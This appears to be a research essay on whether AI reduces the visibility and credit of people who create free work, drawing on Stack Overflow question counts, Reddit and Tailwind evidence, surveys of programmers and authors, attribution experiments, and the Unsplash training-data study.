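In a July 2026 Creative Commons article, Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of OpenMined argue that AI systems can credit their sources: "Not perfectly, and not always, but enough and improving." They reject the idea that missing attribution is an inevitable side effect of the technology. OpenMined is developing its own approach to attribution.

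They are right about retrieval, as the differences between Perplexity's models show. But a page that supports a claim may not be where the model learned it. If a model learned to read dates partly from the date library and then searches for a page that confirms its answer, it may find a blogger's summary of the documentation. The link then credits the blogger instead of the library's author. It still helps the reader, but more retrieval won't necessarily credit the people whose work the model was trained on.

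AI companies could do more for the people their models learned from. OLMoTrace works for any model if the company running the model has its training data, so a company could offer similar searches without publishing that data. Liu and colleagues also cite 2024 work in which researchers trained models to name documents from their own training data, so companies may not be limited to ordinary training, which keeps no record of authorship.

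Companies could also publish a list of the works they trained on. Wührl and colleagues consider this necessary for crediting the sources of individual answers, and point out that commercial services don't publish such a list. A list would bring the date library's author little attention, but it would let her confirm that her code was in the training data.

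## Are creators of free work seen less?

The programmer who wrote the date library can become known for it even if AI models never name her, as long as people read its documentation, ask questions about it and recommend it to one another. When they ask a model instead, they are less likely to come across her. Stack Overflow publishes its records of programmers' questions, so it is the easiest place to see how much habits have changed.

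### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers asked 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) takes these counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
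| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and the site has had more time to delete older ones, so the real fall was probably steeper.

Stack Overflow shows a contributor's name beside each answer and lets readers vote on it. Each new question therefore gives somebody a chance to get noticed, and new questions have almost disappeared. People can still read the old answers, though, and the number of new questions doesn't show how many do.

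AI can't be the whole explanation, because the monthly count had already fallen by nearly half when ChatGPT came out. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* says the decline began around 2014. An earlier article in the same newsletter, *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, points to video tutorials and chat groups on Discord and Telegram, where programmers found it easier to ask questions. Others blame the site's practice of quickly closing beginners' questions.

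Relations between the site's owner and its volunteers were also bad. Wu (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, examines a 2023 strike by moderators and contributors and finds that the conflict began before generative AI, which then added to it. According to the Community Data Science Collective's post with the same title, communities like this one supply training data and get little back, while machine-written posts give their moderators more work.

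### How much of the fall is due to ChatGPT

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. For the unaffected group they chose four other question-and-answer sites: the Russian version of Stack Overflow, the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, and two mathematics sites. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and the free version was bad at mathematics. Their equation, leaving out the error term, was

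log(posts on a site in a week) = the site's usual level + the effect of that week + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0).

The weekly effect accounts for anything that affected all the sites at once, such as a holiday. The estimate of β is −0.163. This means that, over the first six months, Stack Overflow averaged about 15 per cent fewer posts than if it had changed in line with the other sites (1 − e^−0.163 ≈ 0.15). The gap grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023.

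This count includes both questions and answers. Questions alone fell by 10 per cent, though that estimate was not statistically significant. Answers therefore seem to have fallen more than questions. Posts fell by about 22 per cent among people who had posted between one and a hundred times before, 15 per cent among those with more than a hundred posts, and only 8 per cent among first-time posters. The more experienced groups mainly cut back on answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a smaller audience may have made answering less rewarding. If so, the loss of visibility was discouraging contributors within months.

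Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used another method and found a similar overall fall of roughly 20 per cent within 15 weeks. In contrast, however, they found that posts by newcomers fell sharply.

The 25 per cent figure could be too low or too high. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT anyway, which would have reduced posting on the comparison sites and made the effect look smaller than it was, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. But the method also attributes to ChatGPT anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow in those months, as Ibrahim and Zaki point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026).

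The comparison can't explain the later collapse because no unaffected site remained by 2024. People in Russia and China had capable models of their own by then, and models had become much better at mathematics. Between 2016 and 2022, weekly posts fell from about 110,000 to 60,000, or about 10 per cent a year. Had questions kept falling at that rate after November 2022, programmers would have asked roughly 74,000 in September 2026. It is hard to think of anything but AI that could account for most of the gap between that estimate and the actual figure of 969.

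The missing questions did not necessarily all go to a model. Once the decline began, it probably led more people to stop asking, because a site with few people answering is less useful to those who still have questions.

### Fewer visits, according to surveys

Evidence about visits to Stack Overflow is weaker than evidence about posts, because it comes from surveys. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues analysed the site's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers and found that ChatGPT users were less likely to visit daily than similar developers who didn't use it. They were also less likely to contribute weekly, but only by 0.8 percentage points. More than 30,000 people took the 2026 survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), and 64 per cent said they visited less often for simple questions. The 2023 survey recruited people through Stack Overflow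 and related sites. If the 2026 survey did too, both will have missed many of the people who had stopped using the site.

The company denies that any of this is fatal. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community as saying that the knowledge remains, but people now reach it differently. Developers report that they now bring harder questions to the site and use it to check what an AI told them. Companies use the site's answers to train models and to look things up, so an answer that a programmer gets in her editor may have begun as somebody's post.

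This is a reasonable defence of the company, which sells licences to its data, but it helps the person who wrote the post much less. Her knowledge may reach more people than ever while fewer of them see her name. Stack Overflow seems to recognise the problem, since it has brought back Developer Story, a profile that lets developers show employers their contributions. The profile helps developers who already have contributions to show, but newcomers will find it difficult to collect any while the site gets fewer than a thousand questions a month.

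### Reddit, where people kept asking

If people simply preferred asking AI models, other places where strangers give advice should have lost activity too. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this on Reddit, a large collection of discussion communities, by comparing monthly posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. They counted posts in 26 communities where people want facts or advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, and in 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where members mostly share photos and projects. A model can replace much of what the advice communities offer but little of what the hobby communities do.

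Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to those in the hobby communities, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones, so Ibrahim and Zaki also ran 274,411 posts, from before ChatGPT and from 2024 and 2025, through a program that detects AI-written text. The AI-written share grew by two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the 8.3 per cent fall that Gao and Hahn (2025) reported for Reddit.

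They then repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect was zero. Many of these dates still showed apparent effects, because some kinds of community were already growing or shrinking faster than others. The best example is a group of communities where people ask questions for fun, such as r/explainlikeimfive. These communities had been shrinking at about 18 per cent a year before ChatGPT came out, so the 18.3 per cent fall in their posts afterwards, relative to the hobby communities, is weak evidence that people had turned to AI.

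This is a strong reason to be cautious about blaming AI for a decline, including when a maintainer sees her own visitor numbers fall. It doesn't overturn the finding about Stack Overflow, where the later fall was many times faster than the earlier one, but it suggests that Stack Overflow was unusually easy to replace. Burtch and colleagues found no fall in Reddit's developer communities, so Stack Overflow's focus on programming can't be the only reason. They think people go to Reddit partly for company and shared experience, whereas Stack Overflow was built mainly to give correct answers, which is also what a chatbot does.

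The 5.1 per cent rise covers only ChatGPT's first six months, when it was much weaker and less widely used. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, but other events affected Reddit in between, including a licensing deal with Google, so ChatGPT's effect is harder to isolate in the later period. Both comparisons count posts, not readers, so someone who used to read old threads about landlords without posting could have moved to ChatGPT without affecting these numbers.

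### Search summaries and Wikipedia

Readers had reasons to skip the source long before chatbots. Google shows facts from Wikipedia in boxes next to its search results, so a person who wants the height of a mountain doesn't need to open the article. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain what researchers call the "paradox of re-use", in which Wikipedia makes the search engine more useful and so reduces the need to visit Wikipedia. AI summaries also reduce that need, for questions that a box can't answer.

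A summary can also send people to a source. Google began showing AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries, widely in 2024. Ibrahim and Zaki report an estimate by Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) that these summaries raised the number of comments in the Reddit communities that Google indexes by 12 per cent, with no detectable change in posts. Perhaps some searchers followed a link to a discussion and joined in. The writer of the article on tides may not benefit in the same way, because his article has no discussion to join. Readers also can't click through to his article from an answer that has no link, and nearly a third of the answers that Strauss and colleagues examined had none.

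Ibrahim and Zaki cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that ChatGPT had only limited effects on contributions to Wikipedia. This is reassuring about editors but is weak evidence about readers. An article on tides, for example, could lose half its readers in a year when it needed no edits. Individual editors wouldn't lose much recognition, since their names appear only in a page's history, which few readers open, but Wikipedia would become less visible and lose some readers who might have become editors.

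### Tailwind's readers and revenue

Tailwind CSS, a web-design toolkit, is the best-known example of use rising while visibility falls. Its downloads rose, but Koren and colleagues quote its creator, Adam Wathan, as saying that traffic to the documentation was down about 40 per cent from early 2023 and that revenue was "down close to 80%".

Koren and colleagues also show that programmers asked fewer and fewer questions about Tailwind on Stack Overflow. This adds little evidence that Tailwind's creators are seen less, because programmers asked fewer questions about nearly every topic on the site.

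Tailwind shows that a project can gain users while it loses readers. On its own, it can't prove that AI was the cause, because there is no comparison group. A similar toolkit that AI models couldn't use would be a good one, but it's hard to find one that is also popular. Tailwind also can't show how common the pattern is. People heard about it because its losses were dramatic, and projects with steady documentation traffic rarely get news coverage.

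Lost readers also can't explain all of the lost revenue. Assuming both falls started at the same time, the remaining 60 per cent of the traffic brought in about 20 per cent of the earlier revenue, so the average visit earned about a third of what it used to. A Slashdot reader responding to the paper by Koren and colleagues offered a plausible reason. Tailwind sold ready-made page components, and people who can get a model to build them have little reason to pay. If that is right, some of those customers still read the documentation and knew who made Tailwind, so the company lost their money without losing any credit.

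On 9 September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify took over the team behind the Tailwind toolkit. Nichols (2026), in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, reported that the team would move in-house. Shopify was one of the first large companies to build with Tailwind and still relies on it. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, wrote that people install the toolkit more than 110 million times a week. He wanted to give it a stable home and had long wished to develop it inside a real product. Realtime JSer.info's *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (2026) reports that the toolkit stays under the MIT licence, but its paid products will stop taking new customers.

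So the project survived, but the business that depended on its readers did not. Shopify had a reason to pay for the work because the project was widely used and well known. This weakens the assumption in Koren and colleagues' model that users who never visit a project bring its maintainer nothing. It is less reassuring for the author of a date library, whose users may not include a company large enough to take on her project.

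### Whether AI favours work that is already well known

Attention to free software was very unequal before anyone used AI to write code. Koren and colleagues find that of 13.4 million JavaScript projects on GitHub, 1.28 million have at least one star and fewer than 400,000 have ever had another project depend on them. They estimate that a project ranked ten times higher than another typically has about eight times as many stars, though the differences are smaller near the very top.

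AI could make this worse. A person choosing a date library might compare several and try an obscure one that suits her. A model is likely to suggest whichever library appears most often in its training data, and if people accept the suggestion, that library will appear even more often in the next model's training data. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence about which packages models recommend and how popular those packages were beforehand. If the press report on the experiments by Koren's group is right, even the packages that models recommend most gain more in users than in visibility.

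On Stack Overflow, activity fell most for the best-known subjects in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared 69 programming languages and related tags, and found a correlation of −0.45 between the number of GitHub projects and the change in activity. Python and JavaScript were among the worst affected. Questions about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, may even have increased, probably because of interest in AI. ChatGPT was trained on more Python than on obscure languages, so it could replace more of the conversation about Python. Experts in rare languages therefore kept more of their audience, at least for a while. This is consistent with the argument about libraries, because a popular package can attract more downloads from AI users while people talk about it less.

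Citations are the usual measure of visibility in science. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI breaks the chain of attribution, because a researcher who uses a model's output may repeat an idea without knowing whom to cite. The paper does not measure how many citations have been lost this way, which would be very difficult because a missing citation leaves no record.

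The available figures are about who gains from using AI. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that researchers whose work uses AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as others and receive 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. Those researchers may have been more productive or better funded to begin with. The same study links AI to a 4.63 per cent narrower range of research topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. A separate study of more than 230,000 articles found that authors in the Global South adopt AI writing tools more readily, but Western authors still receive more citations.

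These figures are consistent with attention concentrating on fewer subjects and on people who are already prominent. They don't show that models recommend famous papers over equally relevant obscure ones, because none of them record what a model recommended.

Some papers now cite work that does not exist. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. An invented reference may take the place of a citation to a real author, but at that rate few authors will have lost anything noticeable.

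### The experiment with bought stars

Visits, stars, questions and downloads are easy to count, and people often treat any one of them as a measure of a project's success. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether raising one would raise another. In spring 2023 they took 622 new Python packages and randomly chose 100 to receive GitHub stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 stars from an online shop for each of 25 of these packages. Among the 100, the typical package gained 19 stars without bought stars and 69 with them.

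Shen and Sood detected no change in either group over the following months in downloads or in the number of people who copied the project, reported a problem or proposed a change. In a second experiment, they used a script to download 4,814 packages 100 times each and detected no further downloads as a result of the higher counts.

They suggest that developers ignore such numbers because a bad package can break their own software and because they know that stars can be bought. Experiments elsewhere have had different results. In an artificial music market, for example, showing listeners the download counts made popular songs more popular, though listeners risked only a few minutes on a bad song.

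The experiment is limited evidence about the value of being seen, because Shen and Sood raised the star counts without showing the packages to many more people who might need them. A real star usually means that somebody found the project and liked it enough to click, and that person may use it or tell a colleague. The shop's stars came from accounts a few weeks old, and the friends' followers mostly had no interest in the packages. Shen and Sood could also have missed small effects, and a seller of fake popularity would use far more than 69 stars.

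By the end of the first week, the owners of 37 of the 522 untreated projects (7%) had deleted or hidden them, compared with 3 of the 100 that received stars. Shen and Sood think the extra stars may have encouraged some owners to keep their projects up. A difference of that size could easily be chance. If it held up in a larger trial, it would suggest that a sign of approval can encourage creators even when it brings no additional users.

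Presumably only humans were choosing packages in 2023. A coding agent might give stars more weight than a careful developer does, or it might ignore them and choose a name it learned in training. Shen and Sood propose testing this by giving agents the same choices with different star counts.

### Which cause the losses belong to

The best supported of the three ways AI could reduce creators' credit is that people ask a model instead of visiting the source. This is the obvious explanation for most of the drop in Stack Overflow questions since 2022, and a likely one for much of the drop in Tailwind's readership.

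Training contributed by making the models good enough for people to ask them questions. The larger falls for Python and JavaScript are the nearest thing to direct evidence, since the models had plenty to train on in those languages. But these languages also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having more beginners. The pattern also reflects everybody's code together, so one Python expert could hardly have kept her audience by withholding her own answers from the training data. Only the unmeasured loss of citations in science would follow from training alone, because there readers get the idea without learning where it came from.

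Agents installing packages unseen can't explain much of the early damage, because Stack Overflow lost more than four-fifths of its remaining questions between November 2022 and December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Agents may matter much more now, but download counts are a poor way to find out. Tailwind's 110 million weekly installs probably include many by agents, and many by automatic systems that reinstall the same packages every time they test a program. If a maintainer's downloads rise while her visitors disappear, she can't tell whether agents are choosing her library unnoticed, or whether programmers, who at least know it exists, are choosing it by name and then asking a chatbot how it works.

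## How much authors and programmers value credit

The date library's author loses recognition when visitors stop coming, but that matters to her only if she wanted people to know she wrote it. Tunney says respect is her reward, while Brown doesn't mind whether the people who use his accessibility tools know who made them. Surveys can show which attitude is more common, though respondents don't have to give anything up to answer. Licence choices show what people do with their own work, and a few experiments have measured how much money people will give up to have their names on it.

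### Why programmers say they write open source

Most programmers who write free code don't name reputation and careers among their main reasons, as they might be expected to if they wrote it to show off their ability, which the signalling theory suggests. The Linux Foundation's *FOSS Contributor Survey 2020* invited contributors to the most widely used free software and was also open to anyone else who wrote free software. It asked people to rank ten reasons for contributing, listed in random order. The table shows how many people put each reason in their top three and bottom three, according to the full report's Japanese edition, the Linux Foundation's *FOSSコントリビューター 調査レポート (2020年度版)* (2021).

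| Reason for contributing | In top three | In bottom three |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a feature or fix | 278 | 123 |
| Enjoys learning | 276 | 62 |
| Creative, challenging or enjoyable work | 222 | 96 |
| Uses free software, so ought to contribute | 205 | 110 |
| Believes in the mission | 184 | 128 |
| Likes helping others | 154 | 117 |
| Gets paid for it | 99 | 326 |
| Likes working with a community of peers | 89 | 133 |
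| Hopes to advance a career | 83 | 252 |
| Values recognition from peers | 38 | 216 |

Each person chose three top reasons, so about 540 people must have answered. About half chose learning, and about half chose a feature or fix they needed. About 41 per cent chose enjoyable work, 28 per cent helping others, 15 per cent their careers and only 7 per cent recognition from peers.

Credit is broader than recognition from peers, because it also includes being known to users and employers. But at most 22 per cent of people had either recognition or career in their top three.

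Open source helped many more careers than that. In the same survey, 56 per cent said that taking part had been at least somewhat important in getting their current job, and 55 per cent thought it had improved their pay or prospects. These people benefited from credit, but it may not have been their motive, and those who programmed as a hobby might have continued without it.

However, people may rank a reward low and still contribute less if they lost it. Just over half of the respondents received pay for their open-source work, and even they ranked pay near the bottom of their reasons for contributing (Linux Foundation, 2020). Yet their employers probably couldn't stop paying them and get the same amount of work. The foundation itself warns that most respondents had full-time jobs, so they didn't need to think about money. Similarly, people who have always had recognition may not count it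 as a reason to contribute until they lose it.

Recognition may matter more to contributors who are unpaid. The paid and unpaid groups were about the same size, but 123 paid contributors put recognition in their bottom three, compared with 82 unpaid ones. This fits the view that credit partly replaces pay, but it shows only that fewer unpaid contributors ranked recognition low, not that many ranked it high.

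### What programmers say about AI training

The 2020 survey came before Copilot. In early 2024, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues asked 574 developers how they would feel if their code ended up in training data without their permission (*Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, 2024). Among those familiar with AI coding tools, the largest group, 41 per cent, said they would be neither pleased nor displeased.

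In written comments, many developers said they would be pleased or even flattered to have their open-source code used, but not their proprietary code. One would be "pleased and proud" to affect other people's work and the progress of science. Another was so used to seeing people copy open-source code without a notice that they no longer felt anything in particular about it.

Eight developers wrote that models should respect licence terms, including attribution. Their suggestions ranged from a citation beside each piece of generated code to a single list of links to all the training data. They raised this in written comments, so we don't know how many others would have agreed. Developers were also asked who should own the code that a model writes, and could choose more than one answer. About 44 per cent said nobody, 36 per cent the developer who wrote the prompt or their employer, and 28 per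 cent the people who wrote the training data. Ownership is a much bigger claim than credit, so more than 28 per cent may well want attribution.

These developers were probably friendlier to AI than most. Stalnaker and colleagues recruited them by contacting people who had starred, copied, followed or contributed to 30 GitHub projects, nearly all related to AI coding tools. The survey would have missed programmers who had left GitHub in protest at Copilot.

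### What authors say about AI training

Academic authors attach more conditions. In late 2024, MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its book authors whether it should license their work for AI training, and on what terms. AI companies had approached the press, which wanted its authors' views before making any deals, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books*. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 850 authors replied.

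Half of those authors supported licensing or were open to it under certain conditions, typically payment and reliable attribution. About 10 per cent were undecided. The authors answered in their own words, so their answers can't be used to rank the importance of payment, attribution and wide use. Some wanted their work to be widely used, and one thought training made an author's ideas more likely to enter "the intellectual landscape".

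The authors most relevant to freely published work are the 6 per cent, or about 50 people, who would let AI companies use their books without consent or payment. Half of them still required attribution. Among those who didn't, one wanted to be "part of the written legacy with or without my name attached". The group is too small to draw firm conclusions about other authors.

Brand and colleagues call attribution "a non-negotiable demand", which is stronger than their evidence. They report that most authors would prefer reliable attribution when their work significantly informs an answer. Some authors doubted that this was possible. Many feared that a model would misrepresent their work or attribute to them things they had never written, and an author with that fear might rather go uncredited than be credited carelessly. In the second part of their article, Brand and colleagues advise publishers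 to require attribution and to favour retrieval over training, which makes attribution more reliable.

Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* describes a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects money owed to British writers. The members' conditions for accepting AI training were fair payment (96 per cent), permission (91 per cent) and appropriate credit (87 per cent). In the United States, the Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation* reports that only 3 per cent of responding authors thought it acceptable for AI to use their books without consent or payment.

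These figures show that many writers want credit, but not that they value it nearly as much as money, because a writer could ask for payment, permission and credit without having to choose between them. Members of a society that collects royalties have also shown that they care about being paid, while someone who publishes an article for free may not.

People whose income depends on their work may want credit mainly to protect their careers. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 paid artists, designers, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners often demand together as the "3 Cs". They conclude that the role of these three is less straightforward than public debate suggests, and they see the threat to careers as the core issue. If that is right, an illustrator who loses commissions to an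 image model would get little comfort from being listed among its sources.

### The licences people choose

Creative Commons at first offered some licences that didn't require attribution. Its *Announcing (and explaining) our new 2.0 licenses* (2004) reports that 97 to 98 per cent of users chose attribution, so the organisation made it standard and cut the number of licences from eleven to six. It offered to bring back the choice if there was a "huge uprising". Authors who didn't want to be named could still publish anonymously or ask people to remove their names.

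This is the clearest evidence that people who share work freely want credit, because they were choosing terms for their own work and had already decided to let others copy it. But they gave up nothing by requiring attribution, so someone who would have given up a dollar for it made the same choice as someone who would have given up a month's income. Some may not have thought about attribution at all. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Does anyone really understand how Creative Commons licenses work?* (2025) discusses a survey of how well researchers understand the open licences they use, and the article's title suggests some doubt that they do.

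The licence figure is compatible with the finding that 7 per cent of programmers put peer recognition in their top three. The Creative Commons users were a different group, but one person could easily give both answers. She might write the date library because she needed it and enjoyed the problem, and still object if someone removed her name.

Later licence choices are weaker evidence of how much authors value credit, because every main Creative Commons licence now requires attribution. Programmers can still choose a licence that doesn't require it, such as the Zero-Clause BSD licence. Those who choose the MIT licence may care about the copyright notice it requires, or they may be following what other projects do.

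### Why few removal requests don't show consent

Some creators can also opt out of a training set. BigCode, the project behind a large open collection of code called The Stack, lets programmers check whether their repositories are in it and ask to have them removed. If few programmers ask, that would not necessarily mean the rest agree to being included.

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, explain why that would be a mistake. A system that relies on removal requests includes everyone by default and leaves creators to do the work of opting out. The creator of a popular work can't find every copy online or send a request to every AI company. Her request also comes too late for any model already trained. She may doubt that companies will respect her wishes, and with some reason, because studies have found automated programs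 that ignore websites' instructions not to collect their pages.

Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a lot of music and film and stands to gain from stronger rules on consent. Their practical points still seem right. Many creators don't know they have something to object to. In the British survey, 77 per cent of authors didn't know whether AI companies had used their work. This problem is smaller for The Stack, which programmers can search if they have heard of it.

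Removal requests are an even worse measure of how much people want credit. Taking the date library out of a training set doesn't give its author any credit. If she wants people to know about her work, she might prefer to leave it in and hope that a model mentions it. A removal request shows that someone objects to the use, but leaving work in could reflect approval, indifference, ignorance or a wish for credit, which removal forms don't offer.

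### What photographers gave up for a credit

In *What's a Name Worth?*, Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns (2013) measured the value of attribution by making people trade it for money. They recruited 200 people online, mostly casual photographers. Each uploaded a nature photograph and learned that it would compete with 99 others for a $1,000 prize.

The photographers then named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of winning the $1,000 prize, and they would sell if a buyer offered more. Sprigman and colleagues varied what else would happen if a photographer sold and the picture won. One group would get nothing more, another would have the picture shown on a major website without their name, and the last would have it shown there with their name. Photographers who wanted their picture on the website had a reason to ask for less, because it could appear there only if they sold.

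The researchers repeated the experiment with professionals and serious amateurs, who spent an average of 21 hours a week on photography. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the rules, 180 casual and 77 serious photographers remained. These were the average asking prices:

| If the photographer sold and the picture won | Casual photographers | Serious photographers |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | $177 | $440 |
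| Publication without a name | $227 | $339 |
| Publication with a name | $132 | $235 |

Serious photographers asked for 47 per cent less when they could get publication with their names than when they could get no publication. They would receive this benefit only if they won, so Sprigman and colleagues divided the difference in price by the photographers' own estimate of their chances, which averaged 49.5 per cent:

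($440.25 − $234.79) ÷ 0.495 ≈ $415.

The same calculation gives $106 for casual photographers. Sprigman and colleagues conclude that serious photographers value attribution far more.

But these sums include the value of publication as well as the value of the name. The difference between publication with and without a name, which isolates the value of the name, was $94 for casual photographers and $104 for serious ones, or about $223 and $211 after dividing by their estimated chances. By this measure, both groups valued the name about equally, but serious photographers valued publication more than casual ones did. However, the groups were small, and the $104 difference could be due to chance.

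The dollar amounts are also specific to this contest. Each picture had an average 1 per cent chance of winning, so a rational seller might have accepted $10, but nearly half of the casual photographers put their chances above 50 per cent. In another version of the study, with a $50 prize and ten pictures, naming the photographer lowered the average asking price by only 10 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for casual photographers and 31 per cent for serious ones in the main study. Credit lowered the asking price in all three cases, but the results don't reliably show how much money it is worth.

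A third experiment suggests that people may not trade credit for money at a fixed rate. About 420 people offered a photograph to a designer who was competing for $200. Half of them started with a right to credit. On average they asked for $40.17 with their names on the design and $54.94 without, so they wanted $14.77 to give up the credit. The other half started without that right. They asked for $42.36 without credit and $38.75 with it, so they gave up $3.61 to get credit, about a quarter of what the first group wanted for losing it.

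Sprigman and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to people's general dislike of losing what they have. Telling people that copyright law had set the starting point made no difference. The result is directly relevant to AI training because a programmer who published under the MIT licence started with a right to credit. Her position is closer to that of the people who wanted $14.77 than of those who would give up $3.61.

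### Being used without being named

The experiments also tested whether people value having their work published without credit. Casual photographers asked for $50 more when the winning picture might be published without their names than when it wouldn't be published at all, so uncredited publication apparently didn't attract them and may have put them off. Serious photographers asked for $101 less, which may mean they liked the prospect of being published even without credit. Either difference could be due to chance.

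Casual photographers' prices also varied somewhat more when they were offered publication without credit. Sprigman and colleagues suggest that people weighed the good news of being published and the bad news of not being credited differently. Programmers may differ in a similar way. Brown could be delighted to hear that a million people use his work through a model, while Tunney could mind that none of the people using hers know her name.

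Sprigman and colleagues considered whether people might accept less money because they enjoy contributing to knowledge or the arts, but found no sign of it. They caution that Wikipedia's editors may be different. A nature photograph on a commercial website is also quite unlike a software library for handling dates, which saves people work, so the finding is only weak evidence against the view that creators care more about having their work used than about being credited.

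None of the surveys or experiments here tested how people choose between credit and wider use, though that choice is much closer to the one AI presents than a choice between credit and cash. A better test would ask a programmer who wrote a free code library whether she would rather have 10,000 users who know she wrote it or 100,000 who don't. Researchers could then change the numbers until she had trouble choosing.

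### What the averages hide

A motive that few people have could still matter a lot if those few do most of the work. In the 2020 survey, contributors with more than ten years' experience spent a median of 10 hours a week on free software but an average of nearly 16, because a minority worked very long hours. The survey counts each person once, regardless of hours worked. If the 38 people who put recognition among their top three motives each worked 40 hours a week and the other 500 or so each worked five, that 7 per cent of contributors would account for more than a third of the hours.

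Those hours are invented, and the survey offers little evidence that maintainers especially value recognition. Their reasons came in broadly the same order as those of occasional contributors, and 147 maintainers and core developers put recognition in their bottom three. The researchers also sought out contributors to the most widely used projects, so the sample probably included many of the people who matter most. Still, "maintainer" covers everyone from the person who runs a project used by millions to the author of a small date library. A few dozen people who maintain essential projects could have different motives without changing the totals.

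People may also understate how much they want recognition. Saying "I like learning" or "I like helping others" sounds better than admitting to a wish for admiration, especially in a community that prides itself on sharing. Open source helped 56 per cent of people to get a job, but only 15 per cent put their careers among their main reasons. They may have understated their career motives too, but they could equally have enjoyed a benefit they never sought. Surveys of this kind can't establish which explanation is right.

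How much people value credit may depend on whether they are used to receiving it. Programmers who began publishing before AI models expected to keep their names on their code, and the designer experiment suggests that losing this would bother them more than never having had it. Programmers who start today may never expect a model to name them. If a survey ten years from now finds that programmers care little about credit, part of the reason may be that the respondents never got used to receiving it.

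## What creators did when their work was put into a training set

Surveys and small experiments can't show whether creators publish less once a company passes their work to AI developers. Some photographers faced that situation in August 2020, when Unsplash, a website for sharing free-to-use photographs, released 25,000 pictures for uses that included commercial AI. It didn't pay the photographers or let them opt out.

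Christian Peukert and four colleagues compared photographers whose pictures Unsplash had released as training data with similar photographers whose pictures it had not released. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a 2026 summary from Esade, one researcher's business school, says that the photographers whose pictures were released uploaded around 40 per cent fewer new images than the others.

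### How Unsplash chose the pictures

Unsplash released two datasets that day. The full one held more than 2 million images from over 200,000 photographers and was for non-commercial use only, according to PetaPixel's *Unsplash Releases 2 Million Images as Massive Open-Source Dataset* (2020). The smaller "Lite" dataset held 25,000 nature photographs, and companies could use it too.

Unsplash's head of data science later gave the researchers the database query that picked the 25,000. It selected photographs that were still on the site, that Unsplash's editors had chosen, and that image-recognition software had labelled as nature with more than 90 per cent confidence. More than 25,000 qualified. The query took the first 25,000 without specifying a sort order, so the database returned whichever ones it could fetch fastest, and photographers had no say in which eligible pictures were included.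 Pictures with higher confidence scores tended to come earlier, but this explained little of the order.

The study compares 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the Lite dataset with 3,754 who had an eligible picture but none in the dataset. It uses difference-in-differences, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did for Stack Overflow, but its main estimate compares changes in the number of pictures, not percentage changes.

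The comparison group's pictures were also in the full dataset, where AI researchers could use them for non-commercial purposes, so that estimate doesn't measure the effect of training compared with no training. If the programme as a whole discouraged photographers in both groups, the estimate leaves out that part of the reaction.

### What the photographers did

Before their work was included in the training set, these photographers uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month. Afterwards, they uploaded 1.1 fewer a month relative to the comparison group. The share who uploaded anything in a given month fell by 7 percentage points, from 26 per cent. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024), the first version of the study, also gives the main result as 40 per cent and reports that more popular photographers cut back more.

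Photographers with several pictures in the dataset reacted about twice as strongly as those with one.

| Included photographers | Uploads a month before | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.9 | −38% |
| With one picture in the dataset | 1.4 | −22% |
| With several | 5.1 | −45% |

The fall was about 35 per cent up to August 2022 and 49 per cent after that. That month, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the first image generator that ran on ordinary computers.

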